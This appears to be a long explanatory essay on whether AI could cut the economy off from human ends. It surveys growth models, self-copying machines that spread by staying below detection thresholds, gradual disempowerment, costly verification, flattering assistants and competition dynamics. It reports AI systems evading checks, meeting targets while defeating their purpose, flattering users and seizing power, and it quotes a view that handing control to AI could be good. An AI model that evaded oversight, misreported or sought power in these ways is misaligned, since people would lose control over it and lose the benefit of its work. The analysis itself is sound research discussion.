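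Von Neumann assumed that land and labour were available without limit, and that doubling all the inputs would double the output. Workers consumed only the necessities that production required, owners consumed nothing, and everything else went back into production. *Introducing Formalism in Economics* compares the workers in this model to draft animals, whose food is a cost of production, like fuel.

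In the first row of the table, someone who invests two units of steel in a robot gets three back, a return of 50 per cent. The economy also grows by 50 per cent. Von Neumann found that the interest rate and the growth rate are equal when an economy expands as fast as it can. If machines replaced the workers, the owners would have no workers to feed, and the economy could grow faster. The workers would then lose the protection that Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment.

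Yet people who are willing to wait may want a period of growth without consumption. *Von Neumann's model for large random economies* describes the *turnpike theorems*, by which the best growth paths run close to von Neumann's path of fastest growth for much of their length, just as a driver on a long journey takes the motorway even if it is a detour. The owners of a hundred robots get about 17,300 units of steel if they take nothing for ten periods and then take all of it in the eleventh, but 1,100 units over the same eleven periods if they take a third every time. Someone who watched only the first ten periods could not tell the patient owners' economy from a closed loop.

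A real loop would eventually run short of ore, land or energy. It could keep running after that, but it could grow only by using the scarce resource more efficiently.

### Machines that copy themselves

Von Neumann assumed away ordinary consumption. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) instead start with an economy that serves people well and show how it could stop doing so.

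The model economy uses machines and electricity to make a single kind of output, which can become either new machines or goods for people. The supply of electricity is fixed, and machines last for one period. People own the firms and the electricity, and spend their income on the goods. People are best off when an extra machine would add just enough output to replace itself.

Software controls how each machine divides its output. The machine first makes a set number of copies of itself, including the software, and then makes goods for people with whatever is left. In the best arrangement, every machine makes exactly one copy. But an error may produce a few "greedy" machines that make slightly more than one, and Ely and Szentes ask whether these would spread. People in the model can't rewrite the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug it.

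If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can keep greedy machines from spreading. When such machines sell for nothing, a firm that owns one loses money by giving it enough electricity to make extra copies. Ely and Szentes prove that prices like these are possible, but not that a market would settle on them. If all machines sold for the same price, the greedy ones would spread even if buyers could read the software perfectly.

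If buyers can't tell the machines apart, all machines have the same price and get the same electricity. Any machine that makes more than one copy then multiplies faster than the others. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines.

Ely and Szentes are most interested in the case between these two, in which buyers see a slightly inaccurate measurement of how many copies a machine has made. They prove that any inaccuracy, however small, leaves the economy with the same stable outcome as when buyers know nothing.

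Suppose a measurement is never off by more than 0.1, and errors become steadily rarer as they approach this limit. A normal machine makes one copy, so its reading never exceeds 1.1. Buyers scrap every copy made by a machine with a higher reading.

| Copies made per machine | Chance that the reading exceeds 1.1 | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
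| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.001 |

Machines that make 5 per cent too many copies are detected too often to spread. Those that make 1 per cent too many are rarely detected, and their number doubles about every 140 generations. Halving the number of extra copies halves a machine's advantage but cuts its risk of detection to a quarter, so a small enough deviation always gives a net advantage.

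The theorem does not establish how fast this would happen, however, and more accurate measurement would slow the process enormously. If the largest possible error were 0.01, the fastest-spreading machines would take about 14,000 generations to double, so people would have a long time to notice that they were getting fewer goods. The proof also relies on errors near the limit being very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch even slightly greedy machines often enough to stop them.

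Another invented example illustrates the stable outcome. Its numbers follow the model's general pattern, in which each extra machine adds less than the last because electricity is limited.

| Machines | Total output | Output that replaces machines | Goods for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The first row shows the best arrangement for people, and the last row shows the stable one. From the first row to the last, the number of machines triples and total output rises by half, while people's consumption falls from 100 to nothing. An official who counted units of output would report healthy growth. But growth stops at 300 machines, because replacing them takes all their output. Ely and Szentes therefore describe production that continues without consumers but does not grow without limit.

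In the last row, machines and electricity have a price of zero. Anyone with one machine known to be normal could run it on free electricity and sell the goods at a large profit. So the outcome requires that nobody has a trustworthy copy of the old software or can write a new one. That is hard to believe if the cause is simple copying errors, since engineers can compare a copy with the original. It is easier to believe if AI systems train their successors, because each new system is meant to differ from the last. Ely and Szentes mention this use of AI as a present-day example of what they have in mind.

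Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests three changes to the model. The first is to let people offer machines better contracts, instead of only letting them destroy a suspect machine. The second is to consider greedy machines that spread at the expense of other machines rather than people. The third is to assume that costs rise as production expands, which would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. This last change might help less than it seems to, because extra machines already add less and less output in the model, and people still end up with nothing.

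### AI agents that trade on their own

Alexander's loop requires machines that trade with one another. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether AI agents would do so without being told how to run an economy. They set up 24 small worlds, each with six agents based on either GPT or DeepSeek models, and ran them for up to 25 days.

Each agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day to stay in the world, plus 0.08 units each time it called the model. Correct solutions to the three daily cybersecurity puzzles earned 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could send messages, hold elections and give each other energy, but nobody told them to trade or cooperate.

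In a separate trial without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages and transferred no energy. In the 12 main worlds, which had puzzles, they made 86 transfers. They made loans, promised each other access to puzzles, and exchanged votes for access. In 32 cases, an agent could meet the next day's energy charge only because of a transfer.

The trade depended on energy having consequences. In four other worlds, Zhang and Shang let agents continue after their energy ran out, and the agents made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered. They still competed for control of the puzzles. Removing the instruction to survive from another four worlds barely changed how often agents rescued each other.

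AI agents that are charged energy to operate can develop some trade among themselves. This supports one small part of Alexander's story, but these worlds were not closed loops. The researchers chose the puzzles and supplied the energy for solving them, so people still decided what counted as useful work. The agents also could not support themselves. In the main worlds they earned 944 units of energy, about a quarter of what their daily charges and model calls used up.

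### Who would pay for a closed loop?

Alexander himself doubted that a closed loop would form. The first companies had to sell to people, and later companies could sell to earlier ones, so every company exists because someone further along the chain wants something. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. Similarly, one fund may own another, but Alexander thought, without being certain, that the chain of ownership must end with people who invested their money and want a return.

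Kantorovich's prices strengthen this objection. A loop has to outbid companies with paying customers for ore, land and electricity. If it sells nothing to outsiders, it will run out of money. Investors may fund it for a while in the hope of future profits, but they will stop when they lose that hope, as they do when a bubble bursts. Alexander's two companies could escape this only if they already owned the mines, the power stations and everything else they needed.

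This makes a loop unlikely to arise by design, but Alexander thought it could still happen by accident. If there were a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the final customer, and each slightly misjudged what the next one wanted, the mine could end up far from serving anyone. He pointed to two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. He also mentioned a proposal for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could profit from tiny delays in signals. The traders would benefit, but it is hard to see how anyone else would. Alexander did not know how much of an economy could consist of such things.

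The objection also doesn't show that *most* people will have a place in the economy. The invented village kept up its total spending with only ten households buying, which counters the common argument that companies would collapse if ordinary workers had no wages to spend. If those ten had saved their extra income and lent it to machine builders, the village could even have grown faster. A sudden fall in wages might well cause a slump, but production can recover by serving a few rich owners.

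Alexander took this to an extreme by imagining an economy so large that its few billion customers could order glacier water from Pluto. He hoped that governments or charities would give every citizen some shares. He also imagined a rich person setting up an automated charity to fund mathematics forever. The charity would be a customer that isn't a person, but it could direct only as much production as it could pay for.

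### Do real economies invest too much?

A country can invest more than is good for its people without having a closed loop. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond showed that this can happen even in a perfectly competitive market. The welfare theorem fails in this case because new generations arrive without end. Each generation saves for its old age by buying capital, such as machines and buildings, and may keep doing so even when capital is so plentiful that it earns very little.

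Suppose a country has £100 billion of capital and its economy grows by 3 per cent a year. It has to add £3 billion of capital a year for capital to grow at the same rate. If capital earns 5 per cent after wear and tear, it can pay for this and leave its owners £2 billion to spend. If it earns only 1 per cent, people have to put in another £2 billion from their wages, and later generations will have to put in even more. People could instead consume some of the capital now and maintain a smaller stock from then on, and no generation would be worse off.

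Economists disagreed about which return to compare with growth. American company accounts suggested that capital earned about 10 per cent a year, far above the growth rate. But short-term government debt had returned only 0.3 per cent a year after inflation between 1926 and 1986, far below it. In *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency*, Abel, Mankiw and colleagues (1989) avoided this problem by comparing the income that capital generates with the amount invested. If income is always greater by a clear margin, capital is a "spout" and the country isn't over-investing. If investment is always greater, capital is a "sink".

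They found that American capital income had exceeded investment in every year from 1929 to 1985, by more than 8 per cent of national output. Capital income also exceeded investment in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan in every year from 1960 to 1984. Japan invested a much larger share of its output than the United States, but its capital income was also a larger share. In 1984 Japan's investment was 28 per cent of output and its capital income was 38 per cent, compared with 18 and 28 per cent in the United States.

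Geerolf (2018), in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, argued that these figures overstated what capital earns because they included some of the pay that self-employed doctors and lawyers receive for their work, as well as rent on land, which isn't a return on anything people have built. Geerolf put land rents in Japan at about 17 per cent of output, where earlier work had assumed 5 per cent. After these corrections, no advanced economy passed the test. Japan and South Korea clearly failed it, and the results for the others were inconclusive.

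Luo and colleagues found the clearest case of over-investment in China, where investment this century exceeded capital income by nearly 5 per cent of GDP, even without such corrections. In the published version, *Dynamic Efficiency in World Economy* (2020), they expected this to continue for some time. They thought most other large economies had been moving further from over-investment. However, the test is meant for economies that have finished catching up with richer ones, so some of what looks like excess in China and South Korea may have been patient investment.

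Homburg (2014), in *Overaccumulation, Public Debt and the Importance of Land*, argued that over-investment is impossible in an economy with land. The usual reasoning is that land earns rent for ever and the rent grows with the economy, so land would be infinitely valuable if the return on capital were lower than the growth rate. Extra savings should therefore push up the price of land before they pay for useless machines. But taxes on land sales weaken this protection by making land a worse investment. İmrohoroğlu (2023), in *MPK < g*, built a model of the American economy in which a tax of about 6 per cent on land sales led to over-investment. Barbie, Hagedorn and Kaul (2004), in *Assessing Aggregate Tests of Efficiency for Dynamic Economies*, thought the 1989 test assumed too much about the future, but their own test also suggested that the United States was not over-investing.

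A country that fails the test is still very different from a closed loop, because its people put more into capital than they get out, while a closed loop takes nothing from people and gives them nothing. In the first row of the robot table, the robots produce 300 units of steel and all 300 go into new robots, so income and investment are equal. If such loops took over a growing share of an economy, the gap between capital income and investment would shrink towards zero as a share of output, even while output grew. In the United States in 1985, that gap was 11.5 per cent of output, though this figure doesn't measure how many people received the money.

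## Would replacing people with AI cut the tie between institutions and human ends?

Companies and governments could stop serving people long before an economy became a closed loop. Kulveit and colleagues call this process *gradual disempowerment* and think it could happen without any AI system trying to seize power, because institutions would no longer need people to do their work.

### Being heard and being needed

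The residents of the hospital town can vote for different councillors, complain, or pay for treatment elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues call this explicit influence. The hospital's need for nurses and taxpayers creates implicit alignment, which would still affect managers who ignored every complaint.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that today's institutions broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly and sometimes unjustly. They claim that this depends heavily on people being needed, and that people would have less influence as both consumers and workers if AI did the work. We can buy coffee every morning because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because we have wages to spend. Without wages, we would have less say over what shops stock. A strike would not hurt an employer who had already replaced the strikers, and an industry that people refused to work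 in could use AI instead.

Governments have similar reasons to heed their citizens. A government funded by taxes on wages gains from an educated workforce, but it would gain much less if its revenue came from taxing AI companies. Rulers also rely on soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Automated forces would remove that check. Cultural beliefs that ruined a community have tended to die out with it, but that limit might disappear if AI systems wrote, spread and acted on ideas with little human help.

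The next premise is that AI would follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. A company that profits from addictive videos has to employ people, and some of them object. AI might make the videos more addictive without objecting.

Institutions could lose their tie to human ends without anyone wanting that. The first companies to hand decisions to AI would probably do well, and their rivals would copy them. In its summary of Kulveit and colleagues, the careers charity 80,000 Hours imagines a board that later overrules its AI and sees the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy. Students may also choose not to train for a profession they expect AI to take over, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to use AI.

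### How one failure could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues accept that taxing AI companies and giving the money to everyone would help people as consumers, but think it would weaken them as citizens. Governments that need taxpayers have to bargain with them. If AI companies supplied the revenue instead, people would depend on the government for their income, but it would no longer depend on their taxes. The state would become responsible for keeping the economy tied to human interests while losing its own reasons to serve them.

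Something similar could happen with culture. If the government restricted harmful AI-made content, it would gain more power over what people think. Giving voters more power over the government instead would also give more power to whoever shapes their opinions. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence laws and attitudes to smoking.

Kulveit and colleagues describe these connections as neutral towards human values. But they can also spread good influence, as when voters push a government to restrain an industry. So this part of the argument shows that a failure can spread from one institution to another, but not that it usually would. Whether it does probably depends on which institution fails first and how much power people still have elsewhere.

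### Losing a say and losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of what happens, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to use 90 of them. Later it produces 10,000 units and people decide how to use 300. They have more than three times as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90 per cent to 3. If the AI companies using the other 9,700 units then outbid people for farmland and energy, the 300 units might no longer buy enough food. People would then be worse off in absolute terms, even though output had not fallen.

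Economists disagree about whether wages would hold up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a model by Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on. Total wages end up at least as high as before, but labour's share of output falls towards zero, so workers as a group lose only in relative terms. Kulveit and colleagues instead describe a scenario in which wages rise for a while, then collapse before AI can do every task.

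AI can gain power without people losing any. A farmer with better machinery, for example, has gained a powerful tool and lost nothing. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separately asks what else must be true for AI's gain in power to disempower people. A loss of influence may also be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

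### What oil money did to governments

No government yet gets most of its revenue from taxing AI, but some have long relied on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues use these *rentier states* as evidence that governments become less responsive to citizens when they don't need their taxes. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite while asking little of anyone else.

*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, draws the same comparison but overstates it. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries where citizens get free schooling and health care and many have government jobs. Their citizens have a living but little say in government, and they cannot vote out their rulers.

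Researchers have long disagreed about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those exporting more oil tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. But those countries might have been undemocratic anyway, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found that as countries came to rely more on oil and minerals, they did not become more authoritarian, and in some tests became less so. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of revenue that had gone to foreign companies.

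If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the money, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. But the harm Andersen and Ross found was that oil made it harder for dictatorships to become democracies. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is. In that respect, an established democracy that came to depend on AI revenue would be more like Norway than Saudi Arabia.

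The Gulf states raise another difficulty. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but have almost no political influence there. Being needed evidently doesn't give workers influence if their employers can send them home and hire someone else. Schooling is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kulveit and colleagues attribute mass education to states' need for capable citizens, but one of the works they cite, Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), argues that governments often expanded primary schools after internal conflicts to teach obedience. Those governments depended on their people mainly for compliance.

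The comparison with oil could also understate the danger, because a king with oil still needs human soldiers, police and clerks, and AI might replace them too. Overall, the evidence from oil somewhat supports the claim that outside income helps rulers avoid sharing power. It gives much less support to the claim that such income would destroy an existing democracy, and almost none to the claim that it would leave people destitute.

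### When checking costs more than doing

People could also lose control of AI because they can't afford to check its work. Catalini and colleagues model an economy in which AI keeps getting cheaper while human attention stays scarce. For each task there are two costs:

- cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost to verify = expert's wage × time until mistakes show ÷ expert's experience

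Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating a task, but verifying the work is harder to speed up. A mistake in a program may show up within milliseconds, while it may take years to find out that an investment was bad. An expert with twice the experience can judge the work in half the time, but if the expert also charges twice as much per hour, the check costs the same.

Suppose an AI charges £10 to draft a contract that a lawyer would charge £500 to write. Checking the draft costs £300, but the client will pay at most £250 for that. The client may use the draft unchecked because it is so cheap.

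Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of task. AI can do 80 of them more cheaply than people can, and people can afford to check 50.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than people | 40 tasks | 40 tasks |
| People are cheaper than AI | 10 tasks | 10 tasks |

The *verifiable share* is the 40 per cent of tasks that AI can do cheaply and people can afford to check. The *measurability gap* is 30 percentage points, the difference between the 80 per cent of tasks that AI can do cheaply and the 50 per cent that people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues expect the most trouble from the 40 tasks in the top right of the table, which AI can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check, because companies have good reason to use AI for them without checking its work.

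They expect the gap to widen, partly because automation reduces the supply of experts. Junior lawyers learn to spot bad contracts by drafting hundreds of contracts themselves, so a firm that automates drafting stops training the people who would later check the AI's work. Meanwhile, each correction by a senior lawyer becomes data that helps train the AI to work without one. Companies could use another AI to check the work, but if the two systems are similar, they may miss the same mistakes.

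Two further variables determine the damage. One is the amount of AI labour. The other is *alignment*, which here runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely AI systems follow what people intended. The resources lost to work that meets its targets but defeats its purpose are:

leak = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × AI labour

The numbers below are invented.

| Stage | AI labour | Verifiable share | Alignment | Verified AI work | Leak |
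|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 80% | 0.9 | 80 | 2 |
| Middle | 300 | 60% | 0.8 | 180 | 24 |
| Late | 1,000 | 40% | 0.7 | 400 | 180 |

Verified work grows fivefold from the first row to the last, while the leak grows ninetyfold. In the model, the leak reduces the output that people can consume or invest. Suppose that in the late stage an extra unit of verified work adds 0.3 units of output. Because people verify only 40 per cent of AI labour, an extra unit of it adds 0.12 units of output but increases the leak by 0.18. Adding more AI then makes the economy poorer, although each company that adds it may still profit because the losses fall mostly on others. Catalini and colleagues call the result a *Hollow Economy*, in which measured output rises sharply while people lose control of it and get less of what they wanted.

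The model assumes that AI work adds nothing to output unless people can verify it. This is a strong assumption, because an unchecked contract still works if the AI got it right. Unverified work with an alignment of 0.9 may be mostly useful, in which case the table greatly understates what the extra AI contributes. The model also doesn't use data to estimate the leak. The best evidence Catalini and colleagues cite concerns training. One study found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This fits their account of how the supply of experts might dry up, but it can't show whether there will be too few in twenty years.

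They also think the outcome is avoidable. People could train on realistic simulations, and better tools for inspecting AI behaviour would make verification easier.

### AI shoppers that make the same mistake

AI may take over buying as well as producing. Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody can tell a shopping agent everything they want, just as no contract can cover every situation, so the agent will sometimes choose badly. It matters a great deal whether different people's agents make the same mistakes.

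In a hypothetical town, 500 households prefer rye bread and 500 prefer wheat. Each household uses an AI agent that gets the order wrong one time in ten. If the errors are random, 50 households that prefer rye get wheat and 50 that prefer wheat get rye. Those 100 households are annoyed, but the bakers still sell 500 loaves of each and bake the right amounts.

Suppose instead that the agents err only towards wheat, perhaps because a wheat miller has learned how to influence them. Fifty rye lovers get wheat, and all the wheat lovers get wheat too. Only half as many households are annoyed, but the bakers now sell 550 wheat loaves and 450 rye. They see extra demand for wheat that doesn't exist, and will bake more of it. Prices now partly reflect the agents' errors, so the signals that Hayek's argument relied on are less accurate guides to the town's tastes. If enough agents made this mistake,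 a rye baker might close, and even households that did their own shopping would lose out.

If millions of households used the same agent, they would also act like one very large buyer, because one change to its software would shift all their purchases at once.

These errors don't always hurt shoppers. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Dai and Koh showing that distorted choices can push prices down, sometimes by enough to leave consumers better off. Agents can also compare far more shops than a person would. Neither effect makes the signal more accurate, so households might save money while shops gradually stocked less of what those households liked.

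### Where the figures stand

Little of this is visible in national statistics yet. Kulveit and colleagues cite American figures from 2024 that put consumer spending at 70 per cent of GDP and labour's share at 60 per cent. Other measures of labour's share are less reassuring. The American government's series for private business outside farming has fallen by several percentage points since 2000, though most of that fall happened before today's AI existed and so can't have been caused by it.

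National accounts would be slow to reveal a handover from people to AI because they divide income mainly between workers and owners. They record an AI system's earnings as company profit, whether people made all the decisions or none of them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately, along with the money AI spends unsupervised and the share of major corporate decisions it makes. There is no standard measure of how much work AI does without supervision, which is the figure most needed to assess their argument.

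Estimates of what AI could do don't show which work people check. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that AI's skills overlapped with work worth 11.7 per cent of American wages, while the skills where people were visibly using it accounted for 2.2 per cent. AI has become far more capable since then, but an updated estimate would have the same limitation.

### Somebody owns the machines

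Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people could lose their wages without losing economic power. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could copy them so cheaply that their pay would fall to the cost of running them, or governments could tax those wages heavily. Owners could have AI invest their money for them, so they wouldn't need to understand a fast-moving economy to keep their share of it.

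This would resemble the invented village where ten households do all the spending. It could be terrible for the other ninety, but the economy would still serve someone's ends. Davidson thinks this kind of concentration, or a catastrophe caused by AI that disobeys people, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to obedient AI.

Ownership may not protect even the ten households. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it. Workers who lose their savings today can still earn wages, but people with no wages would lose everything if the state stopped protecting their shares.

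Davidson's reply is strongest for the few dozen people who lead the main AI companies and the governments of the countries where those companies operate. If their AI truthfully warned them that they were about to lose control, they would have strong reason to agree to stop, and they are few enough to negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that each AI system could follow its instructions while the larger system drifted away from human ends. For example, a ministry's AI might faithfully pursue the ministry's targets without serving the minister or the public.

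The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Davidson finds the danger most plausible when AI systems don't seek power but aren't fully truthful or devoted to their users' interests. He imagines about twenty AI companies competing to sell flattering assistants. Customers come to prefer assistants that play down the long-term risks, and to think it fair for AI to use some resources for its own purposes. People who object deploy less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks. But Davidson doubts that AI would stay at this middling level of alignment for long, because millions of AI systems would be working on the problem. Systems that were aligned well enough would help to fix it, while much less aligned ones would pose the more familiar danger of seizing power.

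Estimates of the risk vary widely. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that ends in extinction. Neither this figure nor Davidson's factor of ten comes from a testable model.

### An adviser for everyone

AI could also strengthen people's influence. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could have an AI read the lease, and a voter could use one to find the clause in a thousand-page bill that matters to them, then object to it. In principle, every citizen could have a loyal adviser as capable as any official's.

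Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that giving people their own AI advisers would help only a little, because companies and governments would have them too. Companies now rely on human thinking, so a clever tenant can sometimes outwit a large landlord. That becomes less likely if the tenant has a cheap AI model and the landlord pays for a much more powerful one. A company's AI systems can also share information and pursue one plan, while each tenant's adviser would serve a different person. Kulveit concludes that people would still need a state that protected their power.

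Commenters on the essay said that AI advisers with shared values might coordinate much better than people do, which could help tenants act together. Kulveit's research group tried to study how stronger and weaker AI systems bargain, but had to scale the work down for lack of money, so it is unclear how large an advantage a stronger AI would give the landlord. A tenant might also need only an adviser that can spot an illegal clause, even if the landlord's AI is more capable.

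Advice can change what people decide to do as well as help them do it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, considers what would happen if people working with AI produced work that reflected different values from the work of people without it. If the people using AI were also more efficient, they could displace those who weren't, and important work could move away from human values even while people still held the jobs.

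### Would people let it happen?

The argument also assumes that people won't stop the process while they still can. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but none that would slow the decline, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička considers this implausible because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank, an expectation of mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new parties or bans long before the jobs had gone.

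Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who argued that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Armies and governments have also often paid inventors to develop particular technologies. Roland's argument is a fair objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. But Jedlička expects resistance to bring major conflict and unpredictable turns, so it might make the outcome worse as easily as better.

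The disagreement seems to be mainly about timing. Workers who strike while employers still need them have some power, but by the time a loss of influence is obvious, they may have much less. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated surveillance would also let governments stop protests before they grew. Davidson argues that a gradual process helps, because people have time to study the problem as it develops, with better AI to help them, and everyone's incentive to solve it grows as more people lose out. Both could be right about different losses, since people notice quickly when they can't pay the rent but might take years to notice that a ministry no longer acts on what they tell it.

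### If the machines had interests of their own

In the model by Ely and Szentes, people end up with nothing while machines go on making machines. Whether such an economy serves no one depends on whether a machine can be better or worse off. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, shows that the standard theorem about efficient markets takes for granted who counts, and distinguishes four ways of treating an AI system:

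- A *tool* has no welfare of its own.
- A *delegate* chooses on behalf of someone else, and only that person's welfare counts.
- An *agent* counts because it makes its own economic decisions.
- A *welfare subject* counts because its life can go well or badly, for example because it is conscious, whatever part it plays in the economy.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of electricity, of which 90 run AI systems that make nothing for people and 10 go to homes. If the systems are tools, moving a unit to the homes would help people and harm nobody, so the economy is inefficient. If the systems have welfare and benefit from running, the same move would harm them, and the economy may already be efficient. Even then, efficiency doesn't settle whether ten units are a fair share for people.

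Taking part in the economy doesn't settle whose welfare counts. Perrier stresses that an AI system can be a powerful economic actor without having any welfare, and doesn't claim that any present system has it. Even if AI systems had interests, the economy might not serve them. In the Ely and Szentes model, self-copying machines spread because they leave more copies, whether or not copying is good for them, so if they were conscious, they could all be miserable.

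Some writers would welcome a successful handover. Catalini and colleagues describe a "successor view", in which AI welfare counts as much as human welfare. A planner with this view who cared only about total welfare might eventually choose to give the economy to AI. Matthew Barnett, commenting online on Kulveit and colleagues, suggested that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial standpoint. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy, which few people now regret. But the people who gained power when the aristocracy declined could certainly benefit from it, and we don't know whether AI systems can.

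If AI systems flourished, the economy would be serving them, though it might no longer serve people. It would serve a human-endorsed end only if people understood the handover and approved of it. 80,000 Hours notes in its summary of Kulveit and colleagues that humanity might one day be happy to leave the future to AI systems it considered worthy descendants. That would be a choice about what the economy is for. People who had lost their influence gradually, through a series of convenient decisions, would not have made that choice, even if the AI systems flourished.

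## Does competition favour systems that value only growth?

People could also lose control of an economy because others save more than they do. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 5 per cent a year on it. One group reinvests all its earnings. The other spends a fifth on music, holidays and care for the old, so its wealth grows by 4 per cent a year.

| Years | Share of the group growing at 5% | Share of the group growing at 4% |
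|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 72.3% | 27.7% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 0.8% |

After *t* years, the first group is (1.05/1.04)^*t* times as rich as the second, or 2.6 times after one century and 120 times after five centuries. By then the second group's wealth has also grown more than 300 million times over, though no real economy could grow like that for so long. But if the groups were competing for a fixed amount of land and divided it in the same proportions as this wealth, the second would be left with a sixtieth of what it started with.

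The general argument is that spending resources on anything except growth slows it, so those who spend the least on other things end up with nearly everything, even if they aren't greedy and wish no one harm. The self-copying machines in Ely and Szentes's model spread for the same reason.

This assumes that the gap lasts for centuries, but a miser's grandchildren may choose to spend money on holidays. It also assumes that the spending does nothing for growth, but some of it does, because rested workers get more done.

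### All work and no fun

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to the far future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined people who exist as software and can copy themselves quickly, so selection would act much faster than in biology.

In one scenario, people find it cheaper to buy standard modules for particular skills than to use their own minds. They eventually replace so much of themselves that nobody is conscious, so the economy benefits no one, even though it is more complex and productive than ever.

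In another scenario, conscious beings survive but have no fun. Bostrom suggested that humour, art and dancing may have spread among our ancestors partly because they showed a person's qualities to mates and allies. Software could prove its abilities with less effort by letting an auditor inspect it, and a being that gave up play would have more time to work and make copies of itself. This scenario is less likely if play also helps people learn or come up with ideas, because those who gave it up might then fall behind.

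Bostrom did not predict either outcome. He was arguing against the comfortable belief that evolution tends towards better forms of life.

### Rats and fish farms

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) made the worry much better known. Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and used it for competition in which people give up something they value to get ahead, then lose their lead when everyone else does the same. El and Zou alluded to the essay in the title of their paper on AI models that compete for an audience.

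In one of Alexander's examples, rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food is scarce. Rats that give up art to look for food then raise more young, and after some generations no rat makes art. The rats are no better fed than before, because there are again as many as the island can support.

Another example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. If they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone uses one, each farm earns $700. One farmer, Steve, then switches his filter off and earns $999, while the others earn $699. They copy him one by one. Once 400 farms have stopped filtering, Steve earns $600, less than when everyone was filtering, but switching his filter back on would still cost him $299 a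 month.

The blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that making them 95 per cent selfish might be enough for niceness to win. On the simplest reading, a person who is 95 per cent selfish values someone else's dollar at 5 cents, which is not enough to save the lake. Steve gains $299 by switching off his filter and costs his neighbours $999 in total, but he would count that harm as only about $50. He would have to value each of their dollars at about 30 cents to leave the filter on. But even completely selfish farmers would vote for a rule that made everyone filter, and a little kindness could make them more willing to report cheats.

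Alexander also gave four reasons why life isn't already much worse: people sometimes have resources to spare, bodies need food and rest however hard an owner drives them, firms and politicians have to please customers and voters, and people can coordinate. He feared that technology would weaken most of these protections. A machine, for example, needs no rest. A country could try to shelter its way of life from foreign rivals, but in a passage Goedecke quotes, Alexander warned that "there's no wall high enough to block all competition".

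### Can goodness compete?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thought that Alexander's essay did not separate two problems clearly enough. In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025, he tried to work out which is harder to solve.

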